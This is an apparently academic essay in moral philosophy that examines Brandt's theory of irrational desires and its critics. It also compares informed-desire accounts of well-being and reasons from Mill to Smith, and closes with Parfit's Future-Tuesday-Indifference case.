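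Piper argues that Brandt's account of facts and desires conflicts with his Humean view that only desires motivate. In her example of the twenty-year-old, facts and logic extinguish an overwhelming desire to start smoking, and Piper concludes that they alone then explain why the young woman refrains. Brandt has a fairly good reply, which is that the facts removed a desire that could have led her to smoke, without becoming a motive themselves. She no longer needs a motive for not smoking, just as someone who has never wanted a cigarette does not need one.

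Another of Piper's examples is harder for Brandt. She imagines a sixteen-year-old who loses every desire that would interfere with finishing school and is left only with the knowledge that at forty-five she will want to have finished. Getting through school takes years of effort, which the absence of distractions does not explain. Brandt would have to say that some present desire moves her to study, perhaps a general concern for her own future. This is plausible for most sixteen-year-olds, but the example was meant to exclude such a desire.

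### Four kinds of mistaken desire

In *Is Ethics a Science?*, a paper given to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Brandt (1980) tried to show that there can be serious reasons for calling someone's basic values mistaken, though many social scientists assume there cannot. He began with fears that everyone calls irrational, such as a terror of harmless snakes, or a fear of flying that keeps people off aeroplanes even when they lose a great deal by refusing to board. He thought that some values are irrational in the same way. His book sorts irrational values into four kinds according to how they arise.

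Some desires come from false beliefs. Brandt describes a person who cannot relax on a day off because he used to believe, mistakenly, that his parents and God disapproved of leisure, though he may have given up that belief years ago. Piper's own example is closer to what Hume had in mind. A man wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks it would satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, and then finds out that they care more about his happiness.

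Culture can also arouse a desire or aversion artificially, through advertising or prejudice, in someone who has never experienced the thing itself. Brandt's example is a child who hears his parents pity the parents of another child because of the work they do. He grows up with an aversion to low-prestige occupations, although he might have found one quite satisfying.

Other desires and aversions come from generalizing from an untypical example, as when someone bitten by one dog avoids all dogs. Brandt's remaining category is desires exaggerated by severe childhood deprivation. Piper illustrates it with people who accumulate wealth because they were once poor, or who seek power because they were once powerless.

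Brandt contrasted mistaken values with aversions to pain, cold, thirst, loneliness and rejection, which do not depend on these kinds of mistakes. He later extended his list, and the 1998 abstract names seven defects that can make a preference open to rational criticism, including the influence of a temporary motivational state, the suggestions of teachers, and a failure to notice something unpleasant about the object. He condemned a preference with a defect in its history only if reflecting on the defect changed the preference.

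One of Brandt's examples from 1980 illustrates the whole procedure. Middle-class parents are very affectionate when their daughter, whom we can call Ruth, brings home a good report card, and cold when she brings home Cs. She fears being unloved and learns that achievement prevents the coldness. The appeal of good marks then generalizes to university prizes, promotions and mentions in the newspaper. At forty, she is a lawyer who gives up most of her weekends in the hope of making partner.

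If Ruth still believes that success will make people love her, her desire for the partnership is at least partly derivative, and Hume could criticize it by pointing to the false belief. But if she gave up that belief long ago, knows that her friends take no interest in her career, and has no answer when someone asks what she wants the partnership for, her desire is now basic.

Brandt would have the lawyer remind herself that her parents' coldness was peculiar to them, that her friends liked her before she had achieved anything, and that the colleagues who admire her work do not love her for it. She already knows all this, but she has to do more than agree that it is true. She might recall in detail the evening after she lost an important case, when two friends brought soup and never mentioned the law. She should do this when she is about to cancel a dinner in order to work, perhaps for months.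 Others must not praise her progress or tell her that ambition is shallow. If Brandt is right about learning, she will gradually stop associating success with affection and learn to distinguish her parents from everyone else.

If she stops wanting the partnership, the desire was irrational. If she wants it only half as much, it was irrational to that extent. She may discover that she enjoys winning an argument whether or not anybody loves her for it, in which case her liking for legal work has survived and is rational. If she follows the procedure perfectly and still wants the partnership as badly as ever, Brandt must call her desire rational, even though it has the same unhappy history.

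It is uncertain how often this would work. Piper doubts that reflecting on early poverty would extinguish a desire for wealth. It might strengthen the desire instead, by giving a self-made man grounds for congratulating himself. Shope objects to any definition that makes the rationality of a desire depend on what *would* happen in a situation that may never arise. He prefers to emphasize how little the relevant factors have influenced the desire in the person's actual situation. By that standard, Ruth's ambition is already suspect, even if therapy would not change it. But Shope did not think he could turn this into a satisfactory definition, and concluded that nobody had yet found one.

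Brandt noticed that his theory might also class too many desires as irrational. People have learned most of their likes, and a person could try to get rid of almost any of them through discrimination learning. His examples, which Piper quotes, include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and the desire for one's own happiness. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it", not merely because learning theory makes it conceivable that reflection might.

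Piper sees no real distinction between what would happen and what conceivably would, because "would" already concerns an imagined situation, and whatever one can imagine actually happening is also conceivable. But the two seem to differ, since it is conceivable that a teaspoon would dissolve in tea, yet false that it would. Similarly, there can be a fact about whether Ruth's affection for her mother would survive reflection, even if nobody has tried the experiment. Piper has a stronger objection when she says that we can rarely know such facts in advance. This matters to Brandt because he later claims that rational people will normally have benevolent desires, and he needs that claim before anyone has put benevolent people through cognitive psychotherapy.

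### Desires that no fact would extinguish

Some desires might survive for reasons that don't count in their favor. Brandt accepted that a person may have learned a desire so firmly in early childhood that nothing will extinguish it. He wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational," though he thought this might surprise his readers.

Brandt's definition makes a craving rational if the facts would not remove it. Sennett regards this as a serious mistake and gives two examples that look like paradigm cases of irrationality. One is a man who eats compulsively despite being fully aware of the danger to his health. The other is an alcoholic who keeps drinking after his family has left and he has lost his job and friends.

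A defender of Brandt might reply that neither man has fully taken in the facts. Sennett dismisses this as speculation at best, and at worst as assuming what Brandt needs to prove. This is a little harsh, since Brandt's standard of vividness is very demanding and a man who drinks all day is unlikely to meet it. But the reply cannot explain every such case, because Brandt admits that some desires would survive even the most vivid facts.

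A more promising reply distinguishes desires from actions. Even if a craving for alcohol is rational, drinking may not be, because the drinker wants other things too. Brandt mentions a congressman who recognizes in his rational moments that his desire for alcohol must give way if it threatens his political career. The same could be true of Sennett's alcoholic, if he would rather have his family back than a drink when he has both clearly in mind. The facts would then outweigh his craving without extinguishing it. This reply fails only for someone who would still prefer the drink after reflecting as vividly as possible on everything he had lost through drinking, because Brandt would have no grounds left to criticize him.

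Sennett also questions Brandt's assumption, made without argument, that every desire is either rational or irrational. He proposes a third class, non-rational desires, which cognitive psychotherapy would not affect at all. Irrational desires would be those it would alter, and rational desires those it would create or strengthen. The alcoholic's craving would then be non-rational, and so would Edith's desire for mud if facts about mud had no effect on it.

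The proposal has the advantage that nobody has to call the alcoholic's craving rational, but it still doesn't allow anyone to call the craving irrational, and it puts it in the same class as ordinary thirst. The choice between two classes and three is more than a matter of labels, though Brandt might say otherwise, since by "rational" he just means "not irrational". He intends the word to recommend as well as to describe, and even proposes that philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing any point worth making. If "rational" just means "not irrational", a desire that has merely resisted treatment gets the same endorsement as one that the facts support.

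The more general complaint behind these cases is that Brandt considers only how an individual's desires would in fact react, and has no standard for desires comparable to the evidence against which we judge beliefs. Sennett points out that a severely psychotic adult on whom facts have no effect would have only rational desires by this test. Brandt could limit his theory to people who function normally, but Sennett replies that the difference is one of degree, because many normal people have a few desires that are just as unresponsive. Facts can make little difference to a deeply ingrained habit, for example.

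### Is relevance circular?

Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's definition of relevance is circular. Information is relevant to a desire if it affects the desire, and it affects the desire if it is relevant. She imagines a person who wants to drink himself into oblivion after reading in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the article does not change the desire, by Brandt's definition it is irrelevant to the desire's rationality. So nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant information, because any information he successfully ignores counts as irrelevant.

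The charge is partly right, but Brandt could avoid the circularity by dropping the word "relevant" from his definition. He could say that a desire is irrational if some available information would extinguish it under the right conditions. The example is also less damaging than it seems, because the drinker has only read an article. Whether the information is relevant depends on what would happen if he brought it to mind vividly and repeatedly while thinking about a drink, so he can ignore the article and still be wrong to think it irrelevant to his desire.

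But Piper's underlying objection still applies after this change. Suppose that the drinker does everything Brandt requires and his desire to drink is unchanged. Most people would say that the state of his liver is still relevant and that he is failing to respond to it. Brandt cannot say this, because he treats relevance as nothing more than having an effect. He could add a rule about which facts *ought* to affect which desires, but then the procedure would no longer be value-free.

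Piper traces the difficulty to a choice that Brandt made, which she explains by comparing him with Mill. Mill held that the higher pleasures are those that people with experience of both kinds prefer. This might mean that their preference *makes* a pleasure higher, or that their experience enables them to *recognize* that it is higher. Piper calls these the democratic and the elite interpretations. On an elite interpretation of cognitive psychotherapy, a desire survives because the person comes to see that it is rational. Brandt chose the democratic interpretation, on which a desire is rational because it survives, for whatever reason. (It follows that a desire is irrational if it disappears for whatever reason, and Hubin and Allan Gibbard object to that half of the view.)

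Piper thinks Brandt has really described the difference between psychologically healthy and unhealthy desires. She gives the example of an adult who as an infant associated nurture with condensed milk, and who now craves it to the exclusion of friendship and other emotional support. Reflection might well cure him, and his life would probably go better. But Piper argues that breaking an association is different from finding a reason to stop wanting something. Brandt would answer that "irrational" has no further meaning once we have described how a desire responds to evidence and logic. That is a claim about the nature of reasons, which the psychology of learning cannot establish.

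### Facts and logic alone

In a 1983 article that Sennett discusses, Norman Daniels objects that cognitive psychotherapy is too weak, because reflection will not remove some desires that are clearly mistaken. Brandt does not allow an expert therapist, drugs, or rewards and punishments to help. Daniels thinks Brandt could have permitted more powerful techniques for such desires.

It is hard to say which desires are mistaken. If a desire counts as mistaken because reflection would remove it, no stronger technique is needed. If it counts as mistaken for some other reason, failing to survive cognitive psychotherapy is not what makes it irrational. Brandt has another reason to reject stronger techniques. With enough drugs and electric shocks, a therapist could presumably rid Ruth of her affection for her friends, but that would not discredit the affection.

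Daniels also believes that Brandt's general approach to ethics imposes two requirements that can conflict. Justification must rest on facts and logic alone, and a moral code must appeal to people's actual or rational desires, so that they do not experience it as alien. Sennett's alcoholic illustrates the conflict. If Brandt uses only facts and logic, the man keeps a craving that he may himself regard as alien, and removing it would require other methods. Brandt could accept that the man keeps the craving and say that a moral code has to suit people as they are after as much reflection as they are capable of, even if they would like to be different.

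Nicholas Sturgeon had already examined the demand for facts and logic alone in "Brandt's Moral Empiricism" (1982). The demand is controversial because philosophers disagree about what the facts include. A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, may think it is a fact that cruelty is wrong and see no reason to withhold that fact from a person examining a desire to be cruel. Brandt's exclusion of evaluative language is therefore not neutral between the realist and her opponents. He can reply that he wants a method that people with different values could all accept, and that they will not accept one that relies on disputed moral claims. This reply explains why his restriction is useful for settling disagreements, but it does not show that a desire that survives value-free reflection has survived everything that could count against it.

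Sennett doubts that Brandt's procedure is purely cognitive. Brandt took his evidence from therapies that combined facts with other things. Some included relaxation training, on the hypothesis that a relaxed person is more receptive to information, so nobody could tell how much effect the facts alone would have had. Brandt removed the relaxation but kept the repetition, the vividness and the careful timing, which are not obviously cognitive either. Someone can properly believe that Paris is in France without picturing it repeatedly at well-chosen moments. Brandt's best defence is that repetition and vividness only increase the influence of a fact, while prestige and rewards introduce an influence of their own. But picturing a cancer ward may do more than add force to a statistic.

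Drugs, ordinary conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too. Sennett argues that if a desire's response to facts shows that it is the kind of thing that can be criticized on factual grounds, then its response to a drug should show that it is essentially a matter of brain chemistry. Drugs can also change beliefs, but we can say that they do so by interfering with a process whose function is to follow the evidence. To say the same about desires, Brandt would need an argument that following the facts is part of a desire's function, and his psychology does not supply one.

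Daniels suggests that the classical learning theory in Brandt's book is only a fragment of an adequate theory, and later experiments have complicated its account of extinction. Brandt anticipated that his psychological generalizations might need modification. He wrote that he would still have demonstrated how psychological theory can support normative principles, and that others could do the same with future theories. His definition of an irrational desire could remain usable even if the theory of conditioning were abandoned. But if people do not unlearn desires in the way he supposed, there may be far fewer irrational desires than he thought, because fewer would disappear under reflection.

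### Why anyone should care

Suppose Ruth learns that her ambition is irrational in Brandt's sense. She could still ask why she should mind, because the definition alone gives her no motive to change. Brandt therefore tries to show that people have reasons, from their own point of view, to prefer rational desires.

Piper describes three such reasons that Brandt gives. First, people generally satisfy their desires more fully if they act on full information. Second, irrational desires tend to interfere with other desires, as when someone longs for a holiday in the Bahamas but has an irrational aversion to going outside. Third, Brandt thinks people dislike discovering that their desires do not fit their beliefs, much as they dislike discovering that their beliefs are incoherent or their fears unjustified. Psychologists call this kind of discomfort dissonance, and people who feel it want to get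 rid of its source.

Brandt claims that showing an action to be rational must recommend it to every agent, because every agent has desires to satisfy. This argument about satisfaction is much less secure when applied to desires themselves. Ruth satisfies one of her strongest desires whenever she wins a case. Losing that desire would give her more free weekends but take away the satisfaction of winning. Whether she would gain overall depends on what else she wants, and an irrational desire that is pleasant, cheap and easy to satisfy may be worth keeping.

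Piper observes that all three reasons appeal to the agent's self-interest and personal comfort. She also asks why anyone should prefer coherent desires to incoherent ones, and is not satisfied by the answer that incoherence makes people uncomfortable. *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, an unsigned reply to Brandt's book, similarly objects that in his system rational desires are better only if we happen to like having them.

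Brandt has ruled out any appeal to what people ought to care about, so he can recommend rational desires only by appealing to what people do care about. Most people want to be happy and are uneasy when they find that one of their desires depends on a confusion. But suppose Ruth doesn't care about being happy or about whether her desires depend on a confusion. She agrees that her ambition comes from her parents' coldness, that a few months of reflection would end it, and that she would be happier without it, but none of this troubles her. Brandt can still call her ambition irrational, but he can offer her no reason to give it up.

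## Informed-desire accounts from Sidgwick to Railton, Lewis and Smith

Brandt judged whether a person's desire is rational by asking how she would react to the facts. Other philosophers have asked much the same question to say what is good for a person, what is valuable, or what someone has reason to do. People often group these views as full-information accounts, but the views idealize different things, and a desire can pass one test and fail another.

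*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces informed-desire accounts from Mill through Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971). Peter Railton gave his version in *Moral Realism* (1986). *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) contains three related papers, and Michael Smith developed his own view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Bernard Williams's essay "Internal and External Reasons" belongs to the same group, though he requires less idealization than most.

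| Account | What it idealizes | Information supplied | What the verdict concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | The experience of the judges, who may be other people | Acquaintance with both of two pleasures | Which pleasure is more desirable |
| Sidgwick | A person's foresight and imagination | All the consequences of every course open to her | Her future good on the whole |
| Rawls | Her deliberation about a plan of life | The relevant facts about each plan, including what it would be like to carry out | Her good |
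| Williams | Her deliberation from the motives she already has | Relevant truths in place of false beliefs, with some exercise of imagination | Her reasons for action |
| Railton | Her knowledge, imagination and choice of means | Everything about herself and her circumstances, and the laws that govern them | What is good for her, morality aside |
| Lewis | Her imaginative acquaintance with a thing | The fullest possible grasp of what that thing would be like | What is a value for "us" |
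| Smith | Her rationality as a whole, including the coherence of her desires | All relevant truths and no relevant falsehoods | Reasons for action, and rightness |

### Judges, forecasts and plans

On Mill's test, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. Mill relied on the same judges for questions of quantity. Sumner (1992) points out in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* that Mill saw no way to find out which of two pains is more acute except to ask people who have felt both.

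Mill's test relies on the preferences of many experienced judges, so if Edith gives opera and soap opera a fair hearing and prefers soap opera, the other judges can outvote her. Later writers kept the requirement of experience but dropped the vote. As Sobel states the idea they took from Mill, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, morality aside, then that option does more for her well-being, whatever its other properties.

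In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick already defines a single person's future good on the whole as what she would now desire and seek if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and adequately realized them in imagination now. Under this test, Piper's twenty-year-old smoker would imagine the fear she will feel at sixty as vividly as this morning's cigarette. She would also foresee the life she could have if she stopped, so she would be choosing between whole futures.

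Sidgwick doubted that a person's good could rest on this forecast alone. He thought that common sense also treats her good as something she rationally ought to aim at, which a forecast of her desires can't establish. So he didn't quite adopt the purely factual account, though he stated it more clearly than anyone before him.

Rawls borrowed the formula and applied it to plans of life. On his account, a person's good is to carry out a rational plan successfully. The rational plan is the one she would choose after carefully reflecting on the relevant facts and on what it would be like to live by each plan open to her. Rawls called this kind of reflection deliberative rationality. He thought a person should stop deliberating when further reflection is no longer worth the trouble. If she then follows the best plan she could form, she has acted rationally, even if a different plan would have achieved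 her real good.

Testing a plan is different from testing a desire. Edith might still have a desire to smoke and a desire to sing Wagner after considering each alone in light of the facts, but a sensible plan would probably not give much room to both. Rawls's account can therefore require her to give up a desire that no fact discredits, just because it fits badly with her other desires.

### Why Railton's informed self gives advice

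Railton starts by comparing wanting with tasting. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about sugar, about her and about the situation, and an object likewise attracts her because of facts about it, her and the situation. But her wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, so her wanting something does little to recommend it. He therefore imagines A-plus, a version of an individual, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, has complete information about A's constitution, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about means and ends.

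What A-plus wants for herself may be a poor guide to A's good, because A-plus may have become a very different person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how each repair to the simple idea that a person's good is whatever she desires makes this difference greater. She needs information about the thing she wants, and perhaps about the alternatives. She also needs the ability to understand this information and, for some things, to have had the experience. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self longs for a hard problem to work on, but this has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

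In Railton's example, A-plus, the fully informed version of A, presumably wants no more information, since he knows that he already has it all. It would be absurd to conclude that more information would do A no good. Smith describes a squash player who has just lost so humiliatingly that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player goes near his opponent, he will probably hit him, so he should leave the court.

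Railton therefore asks what A-plus would want A to want, or to seek, if he found himself in A's condition and circumstances. Philosophers call this the advisor version, or the advice model. The informed self recommends something suited to the actual self's limitations, rather than setting an example for the actual self to copy. Railton describes a person's non-moral good as roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

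His main example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves the familiar comfort of a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. He might then want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids rather than milk, or at least to act as if he did. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

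Railton says that if Lonnie learned all this, he would no longer want his desire for milk to be effective. This is a weaker result than losing the desire, since Lonnie might drink water and still long for milk. If he wanted milk only as a remedy, the news would probably remove the desire, as Hume would expect, but a craving for a taste of home could easily outlast it. Railton's account can therefore determine what is good for Lonnie whether or not the facts extinguish his desire, which is an advantage over Brandt's test when the question is about a person's good.

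According to Railton, Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of the state of his body and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compares this to an ideally informed observer who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium because the laws of physics make that number correct. The comparison is a little too favourable to Railton's account, since physicists can describe the uranium without mentioning any observer. Railton identifies the facts that constitute Lonnie's interest as those from which Lonnie-Plus would form his view, so it still matters what Lonnie-Plus would want.

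Railton also worries that there may be no definite answer about what A-plus would want. He suggests that we often know how one new belief would change a person's desires, and that we might reach A-plus by many such small steps. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". Someone who pictures the cancer ward before her first cigarette may well end up with different desires from someone who pictures it after twenty years of smoking. (Sobel and Connie Rosati raise a further difficulty, about whether anyone could compare all her possible lives from the inside.)

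### What could an informed self reasonably want for us?

Shemmer argues that the advisor version leaves out the standard by which the informed self should choose its advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish is evidence of his own goals but not of the neighbour's good. Similarly, if the informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual self, it would not follow that hard labour is good for the actual self. Railton could stipulate that the informed self is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting someone's good, which is the notion he is trying to explain.

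Shemmer proposes more modest conditions. The informed self must have good reason for its advice, and the advice must not override the person's autonomy. At a minimum, someone the person could reasonably trust must be able to see why the advice is justified. The account must also yield a definite answer.

A man is about to drink what he believes is gin, but it is bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self wants him to stop wanting it. But if he stopped wanting it while still believing it was gin, his desire would change for no reason he could understand, and it would be crazy to wish that on anyone. The informed self could instead imagine him with all the information it has, but then the two selves would be the same again, and the advisor version of the account would have lost its point. Shemmer concludes that the informed self should want the man to have a desire only if it would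 be rational for him to adopt it on learning of this advice.

The lemonade case passes this test, because someone could show the man evidence of what is in the glass. Matters of taste are harder, as in Shemmer's example of a person who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and whose informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. On a desire-based view, tasting vanilla causes the new preference without justifying it. The informed self has no argument to offer her unless vanilla serves something she already wants.

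In another of Shemmer's examples, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama, and most of us would say the drama would have been better for him. Yet nothing he could have learned beforehand would have made it rational for him to change his mind, so by Shemmer's test his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. Shemmer thinks we must give up either the account or our intuition that the drama would have been better for him.

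Railton has a partial reply. He asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want *or to seek*, and the informed self could want the man to walk into the right cinema without wanting his mind to change inexplicably. Railton also does not require the informed self to justify its wishes to anyone. Shemmer would answer that we then cannot be sure that its wishes are friendly, unless we assume that they aim at the man's good. This seems right, and it makes the missing standard a more serious problem for Railton than the film example. The demand that advice be justifiable in advance is easier to reject, because people often discover what is good for them only by trying it.

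### Gin, petrol and what deliberation can change

Shemmer adapted the lemonade example from one in Williams's essay. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. His desire and false belief would explain his drinking it, and he would be rational relative to that belief, much like Parfit's hotel guest who leaps into the canal.

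Williams used the case to refine the view that a person's reasons depend on her motives. He calls these motives her subjective motivational set, which includes loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. She has an "internal" reason to do something only if sound deliberation from this set could motivate her to do it. Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*, therefore treats Williams as another philosopher who bases reasons on idealized desires.

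Learning about the petrol removes only the man's derivative desire to drink *this stuff*. He still wants a gin and tonic. Hume could say the same, but Williams allows deliberation to do much more than correct mistakes about means. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes his examples. A person may work out how to satisfy several desires by taking them in a certain order, or decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her. She may also start from a vague wish for an entertaining evening and decide what would count as one. If Edith settles on a concert in this way, she acquires a new desire.

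Deliberation can remove desires too. Someone may want to live in the country until she properly imagines February there. Williams thinks imagination can also create desires by revealing possibilities she had not considered. Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, notes that Williams gives knowledge and imagination separate roles. A person could therefore know all the relevant facts about country life and still not have finished deliberating.

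On this view, deliberation cannot produce a motive from nothing. Williams discusses Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that if no sound deliberation from Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist, Owen has no internal reason to do so, and Williams doubts that there is any other kind of reason. He accepts this result even for someone who needs medicine but really has no interest in his own health, though he thinks we would usually suspect that such a person wants at some level to be well.

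*Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several conditions more demanding than Williams's, including Stephen Darwall's requirement of vivid awareness and John McDowell's requirement that the agent be ideally virtuous. An ideally virtuous agent would certainly lack some desires that no ordinary fact could remove. But to apply McDowell's condition, we already need a view about what is worth caring about, and Brandt and Railton hoped to do without one.

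### Would informed people agree?

Lewis and Smith both explain evaluative claims in terms of what people would want under ideal conditions. They disagree about what follows if people would want different things under those conditions.

*Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of Lewis's part of the 1989 symposium, roughly defines values as just those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who badly wants his drug but also wants to be rid of that desire does not value the drug. The ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance, which a person approaches by imagining as thoroughly as she can what it would be like for the supposed value to be realized.

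The definition leaves open who "we" are. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that for Lewis the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself. Lewis denied that his theory makes every opinion about value true, because people can be wrong about what they would desire to desire if they imagined it properly. He also denied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this.

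Smith began with a theory of rightness, and in the symposium he describes it as compatible with Lewis's more general theory of value. He later extended the approach to reasons. In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (2009) holds that whether it is desirable for an agent to act in a certain way is analytically connected to what she would desire if she were fully rational. To be fully rational, she must know the facts and also try to make her desires more coherent and unified, as a scientist tries to unify a set of beliefs. If she is distressed by the suffering of her own child, her neighbour's child and a child she saw on the news, she may come to care about children's suffering in general because this makes sense of the other concerns. Smith thinks the same process can destroy a basic desire that fits with nothing else she wants. Such a desire could be irrational without resting on a false belief,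 and she would lose it through reasoning rather than conditioning.

Smith wanted reasons to be the same for everyone in the same circumstances. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds that neither of the two claims on which this depends is adequately justified. The first is that statements about reasons are true only if fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and the second is that we have grounds for some confidence that they would. Smith's main evidence for the second is that moral argument has sometimes produced wide agreement.

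The second claim looks optimistic. Hallvard Lillehammer points out that Smith envisages the same rational process for all agents, which includes learning all the relevant facts. Any differences that remain would presumably come from what the agents wanted when they started. Requiring coherence seems unlikely to remove all of these differences, because a miser's desires can be as unified as a philanthropist's. If people can reach several equally coherent sets of desires, they can improve their desires in Smith's way and still end up wanting very different things. Agreement among human beings, who have similar bodies and upbringings, would also be poor evidence that rational agents in general would agree.

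Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories of this kind. Lewis can deal with it by letting "we" cover fewer people, but then two people who seem to disagree about what is valuable may only be reporting the dispositions of different groups. Smith cannot do this without giving up his claim that reasons are the same for everyone. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith argues that his earlier answer to whether basic desires are open to reasoned criticism was wrong, and looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency.

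### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Suppose he wants to count grass for its own sake and knows every ordinary fact about it, including that the grass will grow back and that nobody will ever use his totals. He also knows what other people get from friendship and music.

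Rawls accepts that this man's good is a life spent largely counting grass. He says we would be surprised to meet him and would first look for other explanations, perhaps that he counts grass to avoid other people. But if the man really enjoys nothing else and there is no feasible way to change him, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, cites the case to show why such examples rarely settle anything, since Humeans and their opponents report opposite intuitions about them.

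Sidgwick's forecast gives the same result if the man would still prefer counting after fully imagining his other possible futures. Mill could instead say that friendship is the more desirable pleasure, whatever this man prefers, if nearly everyone who has tried both prefers it to counting grass. He might also question whether someone who cannot enjoy friendship is properly acquainted with it. But ranking the man's pleasure below friendship would not show that his desire for it is irrational.

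On Railton's account, it depends on what the man's informed self would want for him. If counting is the only thing that will ever make him happy, his informed self will probably want him to carry on. If a few difficult months would leave him able to enjoy company as well, his informed self might want him to try, even though he has no wish to. Williams would say that he has a reason to try only if he could reach the motivation from something he already cares about, and knowing that other people love their friends would not be enough.

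Lewis asks whether the man would desire to desire counting if he imagined it fully. He might, and he could then truly call it a value when speaking for himself, although someone speaking for most of humanity could truly deny that it is one. Knowing the facts does not guarantee that the man meets Lewis's condition, because he may know what friendship is like for others without being able to imagine it from within.

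Smith's 1994 theory is the only one of the seven on which the desire itself could be open to rational criticism. If all fully rational agents would want anyone in this man's position to do something else, he has no reason to count grass, and his desire can be criticized even though he has made no factual mistake. However, Smith counts a person's tastes among his circumstances, so rational agents might agree that someone who enjoys only counting grass should do it. If they would not agree about anything, then by Smith's standard nobody has a reason to do anything, whether counting grass or performing surgery.

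## Parfit's view that some desires are irrational even if they survive every fact

The man who counts blades of grass enjoys doing so, but in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who would choose terrible pain he could easily avoid, even though he is not mistaken about anything.

Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal about how his future experiences will feel, and who cares equally about every part of his future except its Tuesdays. On any given Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. If a hospital offered him a choice on Saturday between an agonizing operation on Tuesday and a mildly painful one on Wednesday, he would choose the agonizing one. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

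Parfit excludes every belief that a critic might want to correct. Martin knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. People sometimes have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to toughen themselves for later. If Martin believed that suffering on Tuesdays would make him wiser, his preference would derive from that belief, which someone could try to correct. But he has no such belief, and his indifference is just a fact about him.

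Hume therefore cannot criticize Martin, since his preference rests on no false supposition and he has found an effective way to get what he wants. Brandt could ask him to spend some weeks picturing the operating table. That might change his preference, but if it did not, Brandt would have to call the preference rational. Martin's problem is also largely that he lacks a desire, so the facts would have to create an aversion to Tuesday's pain, not just extinguish a desire he already has.

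Parfit thinks Martin's preference for the agony is irrational even if knowing all the facts would not change it. Martin can only explain the preference by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit answers that this is no reason to prefer it.

### Arbitrary lines

Parfit argues that we can learn from Martin's case even if nobody is like him, because it is a cruder version of something very common. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, and will put off an ordeal even if the delay makes it worse. In an interview in *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) said that the greater pain is a reason not to postpone the ordeal, and that the fact that the pain would come later is no reason to postpone it.

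Parfit also imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another man gives generously to the victims of a flood within a mile of his home, but nothing to people a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit thinks it may be defensible for concern to fade gradually with distance in time, but not for it to halve between the fifty-second week and the fifty-third.

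On this view, many strange desires are not irrational. Parfit loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. He thinks the same about hating the squeak of chalk or liking a food that disgusts everyone else. On his view, we do not like or dislike sensations for reasons. Irrationality is easiest to find in our preferences among experiences that we already know we will like or dislike, when those preferences depend on something like the date.

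### From the Deliberative to the Critical theory

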